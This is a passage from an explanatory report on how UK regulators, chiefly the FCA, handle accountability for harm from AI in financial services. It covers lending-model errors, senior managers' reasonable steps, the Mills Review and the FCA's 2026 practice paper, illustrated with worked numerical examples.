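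These controls suit trading better than lending, because a trading loss shows up quickly, while a wrongful refusal may never be noticed. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 loan applicants a week, 1% of them wrongly. The supplier then updates the model and the error rate rises to 3%, so the lender wrongly refuses another 20 people a week. Staff check 100 random refusals each week and investigate if at least four are wrong.

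At the old error rate, this check would raise a false alarm about once a year. At the new rate, it would have a 35% chance of catching the problem in any week. Staff would take about three weeks on average to catch it, and by then the lender would have wrongly refused nearly 60 extra people. If staff checked 300 refusals a week and investigated when eight were wrong, the number of extra people wrongly refused would fall to about 30.

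A manager can therefore estimate and limit the harm without explaining any single output, but only for mistakes that staff can recognise, such as a misread payslip.

Testing can also miss a change in conditions outside the model. Chris Coghlan, an MP on the committee, said that in 2007 he had audited an investment bank's models of debt-backed securities without having "a clue" what was in them. Hall, who worked in the markets at the time, recalled that the securities got high ratings because the models assumed mortgages were unlikely to fail together. A lending model that tests well while unemployment is low could go wrong in a recession for a similar reason.

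Hall added that the required level of understanding rises with the risk, and should be "almost full" where the risk is material. He contrasted an AI trading agent with a research assistant, so it isn't clear where he would put a model that refuses small loans. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England thought it most important to know when a model has changed, and called this one of the hardest parts. According to Burning Cost's *FCA long term AI review* (2026), Sheldon Mills raised the same difficulty when he asked what reasonable steps mean for a pricing model that has bought-in components and updates on a schedule the firm did not approve.

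Innovate Finance is therefore right about fewer models than it suggests, namely those whose mistakes the firm can't detect or whose changes it can't track. The reasonable step may be not to use such models for important decisions. Geale is right that this needs no new role, but his answer leaves managers unsure how much testing would satisfy the FCA.

### An urgent loan wrongly refused

The Centre for Protecting Women Online (CPWO) gave the committee the example of a person in urgent need who is wrongly denied credit (AIFS0050). Such a person might need £600 by Friday to repair the car they drive to work. The data supplier, the model developer or the lender could have made the mistake.

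| What went wrong | Who answers to the FCA | Where the customer can go |
|---|---|---|
| A credit reference agency listed a stranger's debt under her name | The agency for its records, and the lender for how it handles such errors | The agency to correct the record, the lender to reconsider, and the ombudsman about either |
| The developer's update made the model misread irregular wages | The lender | The lender, then the ombudsman |
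| The lender set the model to refuse anyone it could not score | The lender | The lender, then the ombudsman |

The lender appears in every row because it made the decision and is an authorised firm. Credit reference agencies also need FCA authorisation, so they and their senior managers answer for their own breaches, but software developers usually don't need to be authorised. The lender may be able to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, but the customer has no contract with the developer and would find it hard to sue.

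If the developer's update caused the refusal, the FCA could ask the head of lending whether anyone was watching for a jump in refusals. It could also ask the chief operations officer why the contract allowed updates without notice. Neither manager would necessarily be liable, because one mistaken refusal may not show that the lender broke a rule. The customer could still win her complaint, since the ombudsman doesn't need to find a manager at fault.

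She also gains nothing directly if the FCA fines a manager, because the money goes to the Treasury. A complaint can take weeks, so even a successful one would probably come too late for the car. CPWO called for regular audits and clear ways for consumers to seek redress. For urgent loans, a manager could go further by giving applicants same-day access to someone who can change the decision.

### What "level of assurance" could mean

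The committee asked the FCA to explain the "level of assurance" it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI. Assurance is evidence that gives a manager good reason to believe a system works as intended and that its controls would catch a problem. How strong that evidence has to be should presumably depend on the harm the system could do to customers, as in this illustration.

| What the manager might have to show | Tool that helps staff search company policies | Model that refuses loans |
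|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Short description of the tool | Written definition of a good outcome for applicants |
| Testing | Trial by the staff who will use it | Independent tests, with separate results for vulnerable customers |
| Supplier | Standard contract | Notice of changes, and time to test them first |
| Monitoring | Staff report errors | Regular checks of refusals, with an error rate that triggers action |
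| Stopping | Staff go back to searching by hand | Rehearsed plan for staff to take over applications |

Some of this matches what the regulators told the committee. Geale said supervisors would look at what a firm designed a product to do, the outcomes it produced and the controls in place, rather than at the code. He gave a dedicated AI risk committee as an example of good practice. His colleague Jessica Rusu said a lender should record which variables best predict its decisions.

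Firms could build on the regulators' existing expectations on model risk management, outsourcing and operational resilience, which Addleshaw Goddard lists among the frameworks that apply to AI. But according to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review found that general-purpose models need more than a single validation at the start, because their performance can drift. A good test result may therefore give a manager little assurance about the model a few months later.

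The table also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much checking is enough. In the earlier example, checking 300 refusals a week instead of 100 would spare about 30 people from a wrongful refusal after a bad update, but staff would have three times as many files to read. A manager can put this choice to the board and record the reasons for it, but can't know whether the FCA would later accept a decision to check only 100. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reports that legal experts were asking the FCA in January 2026 to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, said the FCA's October practice paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations".

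### Whether uncertainty slows adoption

The FCA has acknowledged that the Senior Managers Regime can put firms off using AI. In June 2025 Rathi and Edwards wrote that firms worry about who is responsible when third parties develop AI tools, and that this "can lead to reluctance", especially under the regime. This is better evidence than complaints from trade bodies, because the FCA has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of its own regime. The committee cited three sources for the effect, including TRAIS, an academic research project that does not itself have to decide whether to use AI with customers. Rathi and Edwards also reported that industry saw uncertainty and lack of familiarity, rather than regulation, as the main obstacles to innovation.

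When the regulators consulted on AI in 2022, however, respondents said that firms' governance structures and frameworks such as the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient to address its risks, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23*. That consultation began before generative AI was widespread in finance. The share of surveyed firms using AI has since reached 86%, so uncertainty has not stopped adoption in general, but it could still be holding back riskier uses, such as letting AI make decisions about customers.

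Geale also thought firms were adopting AI cautiously because of the regime, but he presented this as reassuring. Whether the caution is reassuring depends on why a firm holds back. If a lender delays a model because nobody has tested it on people with irregular incomes, the regime is protecting customers. If a lender shelves a well-tested model that would approve more good borrowers, because no manager knows how much testing is enough, those borrowers lose out. The evidence doesn't show how common either case is. The regulators could find out by asking firms which AI projects they had dropped and whether clearer guidance would have changed the decision.

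### What the Mills Review concluded

The Mills Review found that the overall regulatory framework, including the Senior Managers Regime, "remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*). But according to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review expected the regime to come under increasing pressure as firms move from AI that assists staff to AI that acts for them, and recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation.

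No firm told the review that the accountability model should change. Many wanted clearer guidance, and the review recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous. The recommendation supports part of Innovate Finance's complaint, since the review would not have needed to make it if managers already knew what to show.

The review also supported keeping individuals accountable because a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Suppose a firm expects to earn £20m by launching a chatbot before testing is complete, and sees a 25% chance of a £30m fine. The expected fine is £7.5m, so the launch looks profitable. But the manager who has to approve it might refuse, because a personal fine or a ban from the industry could end their career. This deterrent depends on managers believing that the FCA could prove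 a case against them, and so far no AI case has tested that belief.

The government is also reforming the regime, aiming to cut the regulatory burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Less paperwork does not necessarily weaken the reasonable-steps test, but the FCA will still need accurate records of who was responsible for a model when it went wrong.

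## What the committee asked of the FCA and what the FCA has published

A manager who approves a lending model can't know in advance how much testing would satisfy the FCA. The committee recommended that the FCA reduce this kind of uncertainty by publishing comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of 2026 on:

- (a) how existing consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI; and
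- (b) accountability for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers under the Senior Managers Regime.

HFW also lists recommendations that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority run AI-specific stress tests and that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties". Designation would let the regulators oversee suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. Both steps would mainly protect the system from a crash or an outage, so individual customers have more to gain from the guidance.

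The guidance would still not cover all the harms the committee listed. It could help a borrower refused by a bank's model, but it could not bind the company behind ChatGPT, so the FCA could carry out the recommendation in full and still leave most of the harm from unregulated chatbots unaddressed. Nor could it bind fraudsters; it could only tell banks how to use AI well to catch fraud.

### The charge of "wait and see"

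"Wait and see" can mean that a regulator isn't looking for harm, or that it is looking but hasn't told firms what to do. The FCA could show that it was looking. In evidence published by UK Parliament, its witnesses told the committee in October 2025 that it monitored complaints and social media. It also surveyed firms with the Bank of England. Tom Mutton of the Bank told the same hearing that only 34% of managers in that survey felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

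The FCA also set up an AI Lab in October 2024 and confirmed a scheme called AI Live Testing in September 2025, according to Addleshaw Goddard. In Live Testing, firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. Another scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms access to datasets, software and computing power for earlier experiments.

The FCA was weaker at telling firms what to do. Its "AI Update", published in April 2024, explained how existing rules apply to AI, but trade bodies still complained to the committee in 2025 that firms had to interpret general rules for themselves. These bodies employ people to read regulators' publications, so the update probably did not answer their questions. The committee's criticism is therefore fairer when applied to the FCA's guidance than to its monitoring, although the monitoring also had gaps.

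### Which harms the FCA's methods could detect

The FCA's methods suit some of the four harms much better than others.

| Method | Opaque decisions | Exclusion | Chatbot advice | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring complaints | Some cases, if customers object to a poor explanation | Few, because customers rarely know how others fared | Few, because the ombudsman generally can't take them | Many, because victims usually notice the loss |
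| Monitoring social media | Some | Few | Some, once users discover a mistake | Some, including new types of scam |
| Surveying firms | How well firms understand their models | Whether firms test for bias | Nothing about general-purpose chatbots | How firms use AI to detect fraud |
| AI Live Testing | Faults in the systems firms enter | Unequal outcomes, if enough people from each group take part | Faults in firms' own tools | Faults in banks' detection systems |
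| Supercharged Sandbox | Faults before launch | Bias, if the data record the relevant groups | Faults in firms' own tools | Faults in banks' detection systems |

Monitoring complaints works best when a harm is obvious to its victims. Suppose a lender normally receives 5,000 complaints a year, and a new model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 5% of them complain, the lender receives 50 more complaints. The yearly total can easily vary by 70 in either direction by chance, so it would not reveal the problem. Someone who read the complaints might notice that 50 people with irregular wages had described similar refusals.

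Live Testing can find mistakes that customers don't notice, because the firm can check the outcomes itself. But a trial may include too few people from the groups most at risk. Suppose 5,000 customers take part, of whom 250 are vulnerable, and the system produces bad outcomes for 2% of customers overall but 4% of vulnerable ones. The firm would expect ten bad outcomes among the vulnerable customers, compared with five at the overall rate. If it investigated only when it found at least ten, it would have only a slightly better than even chance of noticing the problem.

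Firms also choose whether to enter a system in Live Testing. A careful firm has more reason to show its model to the regulator than a firm that suspects its model is unfair. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* gives examples of the customer-facing uses in Live Testing in December 2025: handling complaints, helping people spend and save sensibly, supporting financial advice, and resolving debts. None involves refusing a loan or pricing an insurance policy, the decisions that most worried the committee.

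The FCA could fill some of these gaps by running its own tests. It could give lenders invented applicants who differ in only one respect, require the lenders to run them through their models, and compare the results. BBC Verify did something similar with car insurance quotes. The FCA could also ask the leading chatbots the same 100 questions about pensions and debt every few months. Neither test would depend on a customer noticing a mistake or a firm volunteering.

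### Whether unclear rules put consumers at risk

The committee argued that unclear rules increase the risk to consumers, but it also had evidence that they slow adoption, which would seem to reduce that risk. Both claims can be true if uncertainty puts off careful firms more than careless ones.

Suppose ten lenders each receive 10,000 applications a year from people who would repay. Eight are careful, and their AI would wrongly refuse 1% of these people. The other two are careless, and their AI would wrongly refuse 5%. If the rules are unclear, four of the careful lenders keep their older methods, which wrongly refuse 2%.

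| Situation | Lenders using AI | Wrongly refused by AI | Wrongly refused in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rules | 4 careful, 2 careless | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| Guidance reassures the careful lenders | 8 careful, 2 careless | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Guidance also halves the careless lenders' errors | 8 careful, 2 careless | 1,300 | 1,300 |

In this example, clearer rules first increase the number of people harmed by AI, because more lenders use it. The total number of wrongful refusals still falls, because the careful lenders' AI makes fewer of them than the methods it replaces. If those older methods had wrongly refused only 0.5%, the total would have risen from 1,600 to 1,800.

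Guidance is more likely to protect consumers if it changes what careless lenders do. These lenders may be the least likely to read it, so its effect could depend on whether FCA supervisors use it when they visit. The committee lacked the data to show what share of British firms are careless, so its argument is plausible but unproven.

### The replies of April 2026

The Treasury Committee published the replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April 2026 in its *7th Special Report* (2026). The Bank's reply had been public since 24 March, according to the committee's inquiry page. Wiles reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label.

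The Treasury replied that it supports safe adoption of AI rather than adoption regardless of risk, and that existing rules require firms to manage technology risks. It disputed that the overall framework was ineffective. It was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026.

In 2023 the Bank issued principles on managing the risk of models in banks. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them in 2026. This supports the Bank's claim that it had not simply waited. It also weakens the argument that regulators must choose between rules that last and rules that deal with AI, because the Bank had combined the two.

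The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents, particularly in payments and financial markets. The payments work could help consumers as well as the financial system, because the refund rules may not cover losses when a fraudster tricks an agent.

The FCA pointed to a year of extensive contact with industry, its testing schemes and its 2024 AI Update. It also expected the Mills Review to add to its evidence. Gerace (2026) reports in *UK financial regulators reject AI 'wait-and-see' criticism from lawmakers* that the Bank and the FCA both said they had been actively monitoring AI's risks and opportunities. This shows that they were looking for harm, which was the easier part of the criticism to answer. Monitoring does not show a lender how to apply the Consumer Duty to a model that turns down applicants, and the AI Update was already in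 force when firms complained.

The FCA rejected the committee's criticism but accepted at least part of its remedy. According to LawFuel's reprint of the Latham & Watkins briefing, the FCA promised further guidance after the committee reported. Addleshaw Goddard describes the plan as guidance on good and bad practice, with no new rules for AI.

### The Mills Review

The Mills Review appeared on 6 July 2026, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presented it as following the MPs' criticism. But Sheldon Mills examined how AI could change retail financial services into the 2030s, whereas the committee had asked the FCA how firms should apply today's rules to the AI systems they already have.

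Mills expects AI to do a growing share of the work in financial services by 2030. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, he describes five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous. At one end is an "operator" who uses AI as a tool. Further along are a "collaborator" who plans and acts with AI, and then someone who receives AI's comparison of the options and its recommendation. Towards the far end, people set limits and give permissions, and AI agents act within them.

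The spectrum is useful because the same rule can require different checks at different points on it. When a saver asks a bank's AI tool to explain an account, the bank mainly needs to check that the explanation is right. When the tool recommends one account out of 50, the bank also needs to check which accounts it leaves out and whether it favours the bank's own. If an agent can move the money by itself, the saver may not notice a bad choice until months later, so the bank needs limits on what the agent can do and a way to reverse mistakes.

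Mills relied on existing frameworks and did not recommend a separate regulatory regime for AI. Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* lists these frameworks as the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime, the operational resilience requirements and the new regime for critical third parties. Mills also expected AI to make fraud, impersonation and identity theft more sophisticated, while improving firms' defences.

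Two of his seven recommendations bear directly on the committee's concerns. He asked the FCA to clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous, which is close to part (b) of the committee's request. He also asked it to review general-purpose chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter, which the committee's proposed guidance would not have covered.

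In October, the FCA said it was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. This is a weak commitment, because it could mean anything from drafting formal guidance to discussing a recommendation in a supervisor's meeting with a bank.

### What the October 2026 practice paper covers

The FCA published its practice paper on 19 October, ten weeks before the committee's deadline. It took the paper's examples from firms in its AI Lab, its supervisory work and its contacts with industry.

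This is a good way to find practices that firms can follow, because a firm has already tried each one, but it is unreliable for estimating how common those practices are. Firms choose to join the Lab, and supervisors tend to look where they expect trouble. Lawyers say the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, but that figure has the same limitation. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many firms the FCA examined and how serious the failings were.

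The paper covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running when something goes wrong). *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) summarised the paper as a call for firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience.

**The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers.** Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quotes Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, who said this part matters most where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. He argued that each use of AI in an insurer brings different risks and needs its own controls. For example, an insurer could use the same model to sort post and to reject claims, but a mistake in sorting post is much easier to put right.

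Vulnerable customers can also lose out even when the model makes no mistakes. The law firm Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA wants firms to protect people who can't use an AI system, as well as those it treats badly. Suppose an insurer moves its claims service to a chatbot, and 95% of customers get their money faster while the other 5% give up because they can't manage the conversation. If the insurer measures only completed claims, its average payout time will improve and the customers who gave up won't be counted.

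Examples of good governance can help with the practical questions in part (b) of the committee's request, such as who should approve a model and what the board should see. They can't change what the FCA must prove against a manager, because Parliament set that in law. They are also less useful for judging how much evidence is enough, because a firm could copy another firm's monthly AI committee exactly and still not know whether its own model refuses the wrong people.

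**Operational resilience.** The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The obvious danger is an outage. If an insurer's claims service depends on one supplier's model and the model fails after a storm, the insurer needs staff or another system to process claims.

When lenders rely on the same supplier, exclusion can also get worse, even when the supplier's systems are working. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all buy the same model and use the same cut-off, all three will refuse one in ten, because the model makes the same mistake each time. Real lenders would fall between these two figures, since they use different data and rules. An applicant's main protection against a bad decision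 is to try another lender, and a shared model removes some of that protection even if no individual lender becomes less accurate.

A single lender can't easily see this problem because it doesn't know what its competitors have bought, but the FCA could ask all of them. The critical third parties regime is meant to stop a supplier's failure from threatening the financial system, so it isn't designed to catch a model that runs without technical faults but wrongly refuses applicants.

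### The paper's legal status

The paper is a collection of examples and does not have the status of formal FCA guidance, though lawyers and journalists have often called it guidance.

An FCA description of poor practice could still affect a dispute. Suppose the FCA says it is poor practice to let a supplier update a lending model without testing the new version. A lender does this anyway, and the updated model wrongly refuses 500 applicants. The FCA would still have to show that the lender broke a rule, such as the duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm. But the lender would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a problem the regulator had publicly described.

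A lender that followed an example of good practice could cite it as evidence that it had acted reasonably, but the FCA could reply that the example came from a smaller firm or a less risky product. The paper may therefore help the FCA criticise a firm more than it helps the firm defend itself.

The FCA can update a web page faster than formal guidance, which normally requires a consultation. It can add an example as soon as its supervisors see something new, and it updated the page on 1 December, six weeks after publication. Because AI changes quickly, frequent small additions may be more useful than a finished document that arrives a year late, although firms have to check the page again for changes.

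### The statement on AI agents

*Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out the FCA's expectations for AI agents in financial services. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so it covers some companies that the practice paper leaves out.

It is less clear what those companies must do about it. The FCA can't fine a company outside the regulatory perimeter just for ignoring an expectation.

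But agents may bring more companies inside the perimeter. An agent that chooses and buys an insurance policy would remove the difference Geale saw between chatbots and price comparison websites. A company planning such a product would therefore have reason to read the statement, even if its existing chatbot is unregulated.

The timing makes sense because few firms let agents act with much freedom, so the FCA can influence products before companies have built them. Acting before complaints arrive answers the committee's criticism better than the list of activities in the FCA's April reply. But the committee's four harms mostly involve systems that people already use, and agents are a small part of the current problem.

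### The FCA's own use of AI

Jessica Rusu gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), at a Bloomberg event on the day the practice paper came out. According to LawFuel, she confirmed that the FCA was becoming an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA plans to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and step in sooner when it finds a problem.

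This could make the FCA's existing methods better at finding harm. In the earlier example of 50 complaints hidden among 5,000, software could group the complaints by subject and show that 50 people with irregular wages had the same problem. It could do this for every lender at once, which the FCA's staff could not.

It would not help with people who never complain. To find them, the FCA would need data on applicants and claimants as well as complaints, including ethnicity and disability data that many firms don't collect. Without that data, the FCA could become much quicker at spotting fraud and poor service but still learn little more about exclusion.

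### How far the FCA has met the request

The table compares the FCA's publications with the committee's request and with the four harms, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Request or harm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish by the end of 2026 | Answered | The practice paper came out on 19 October |
| (a) How consumer protection rules apply | Partly answered | The paper has examples on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, but they are not formal guidance |
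| (b) Who is accountable | Partly answered | The paper covers governance, and the existing regime still applies |
| (b) Level of assurance | Partly answered at most | Mills asked for more clarity in July, and Rundle still found little in the paper |
| Opaque credit and insurance decisions | Partly answered | The Consumer Duty examples are relevant, but the ICO's detailed guidance on automated decisions is still a draft |
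| Exclusion | Partly answered | The paper covers vulnerable customers, but not everyone who is shut out is vulnerable |
| Advice from unregulated chatbots | Untouched by the practice paper | The paper is for financial firms, and the FCA has only asked AI providers for disclaimers |
| Fraud | Untouched as a subject of its own | Fraud is not one of the paper's three areas, though the refund rules apply whether or not a fraudster uses AI |

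The entry on exclusion depends on the difference between vulnerable and excluded customers. A recent migrant with a good salary, good health and no British credit history may not count as vulnerable in the FCA's sense, but a lender may still refuse them based on its model. Examples about vulnerable customers would help this person only if the lender applied the same care to everybody.

In the FCA's defence, the committee did not ask it for guidance on chatbots outside the perimeter or on fraudsters, and it has other work on both, including the possible review of the perimeter. But the committee used all four harms to justify its criticism, and only two of them arise mainly from decisions by the firms the guidance was meant to help.

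On part (a), much depends on what "comprehensive" means. A paper based on practices the FCA has observed at firms will be strongest where many firms already use AI and weakest where firms have held back because they were unsure of the rules. A lender that has shelved a model because nobody has tried anything like it may most need guidance and be least likely to find a matching example.

On part (b), the FCA could go further without setting a single standard for every firm. It could publish three worked cases, such as a tool for searching company policies, a chatbot for claims and a model that refuses loans, and explain what evidence it would expect a manager to have for each. A firm could then judge where its own system falls between them. The FCA may be reluctant because firms might do only what the cases require, which is a real drawback. But without a benchmark, managers must guess how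 much evidence they need, and some will gather too little.

### Reactions

The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the committee's report in January. According to the CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*, the society's Matthew Connell thought good governance could deal with the risks without regulation specific to AI. He pointed to the government's five principles for AI, which include fairness, transparency and a way to challenge decisions. Those principles are even more general than the Consumer Duty, so they would not resolve the questions that the trade bodies put to the committee.

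TheCityUK asked the Mills Review for "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to particular uses of AI, especially where a firm relies on a long chain of suppliers or on unregulated technology companies. The FCA's concern about overreliance covers part of this problem. A firm can reduce its dependence on one supplier by arranging a backup, but it may still be unable to find out how either supplier trained its model.

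Lawyers have disagreed about how much the practice paper helps. In July TLT expected it to set "clearer benchmarks" for firms. In November Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations.

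These views can be reconciled. A compliance team can turn a list of good and poor practices into a checklist, which is an improvement on having only general rules. But a senior manager who faces a personal fine wants to know how much checking is enough, and may not learn that from a list of examples.

Latham & Watkins also expects more supervisory scrutiny of AI, and lawyers quoted by Law360 expect enforcement. Law firms benefit when their clients worry about enforcement, so their predictions deserve some caution. They are plausible here because the FCA has now described poor practice in public and plans to automate more of its supervision. An enforcement case would also give firms a decision on whether a particular set of checks was good enough, which the paper can't do, but it would come too late for the customers involved.

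Bradley responded more favourably. He called the findings "a timely reminder that AI is not a regulatory free pass" and wanted firms to have clear accountability and proper controls.

The latest publication on the committee's inquiry page is the set of replies from April, so the committee has not formally assessed the practice paper as part of the inquiry. If it questions the FCA about the paper, it would learn more by asking about a specific case than by discussing "wait and see" again. MPs could ask whether the FCA would accept a lender checking 100 of the 1,000 refusals it makes each week, and why.
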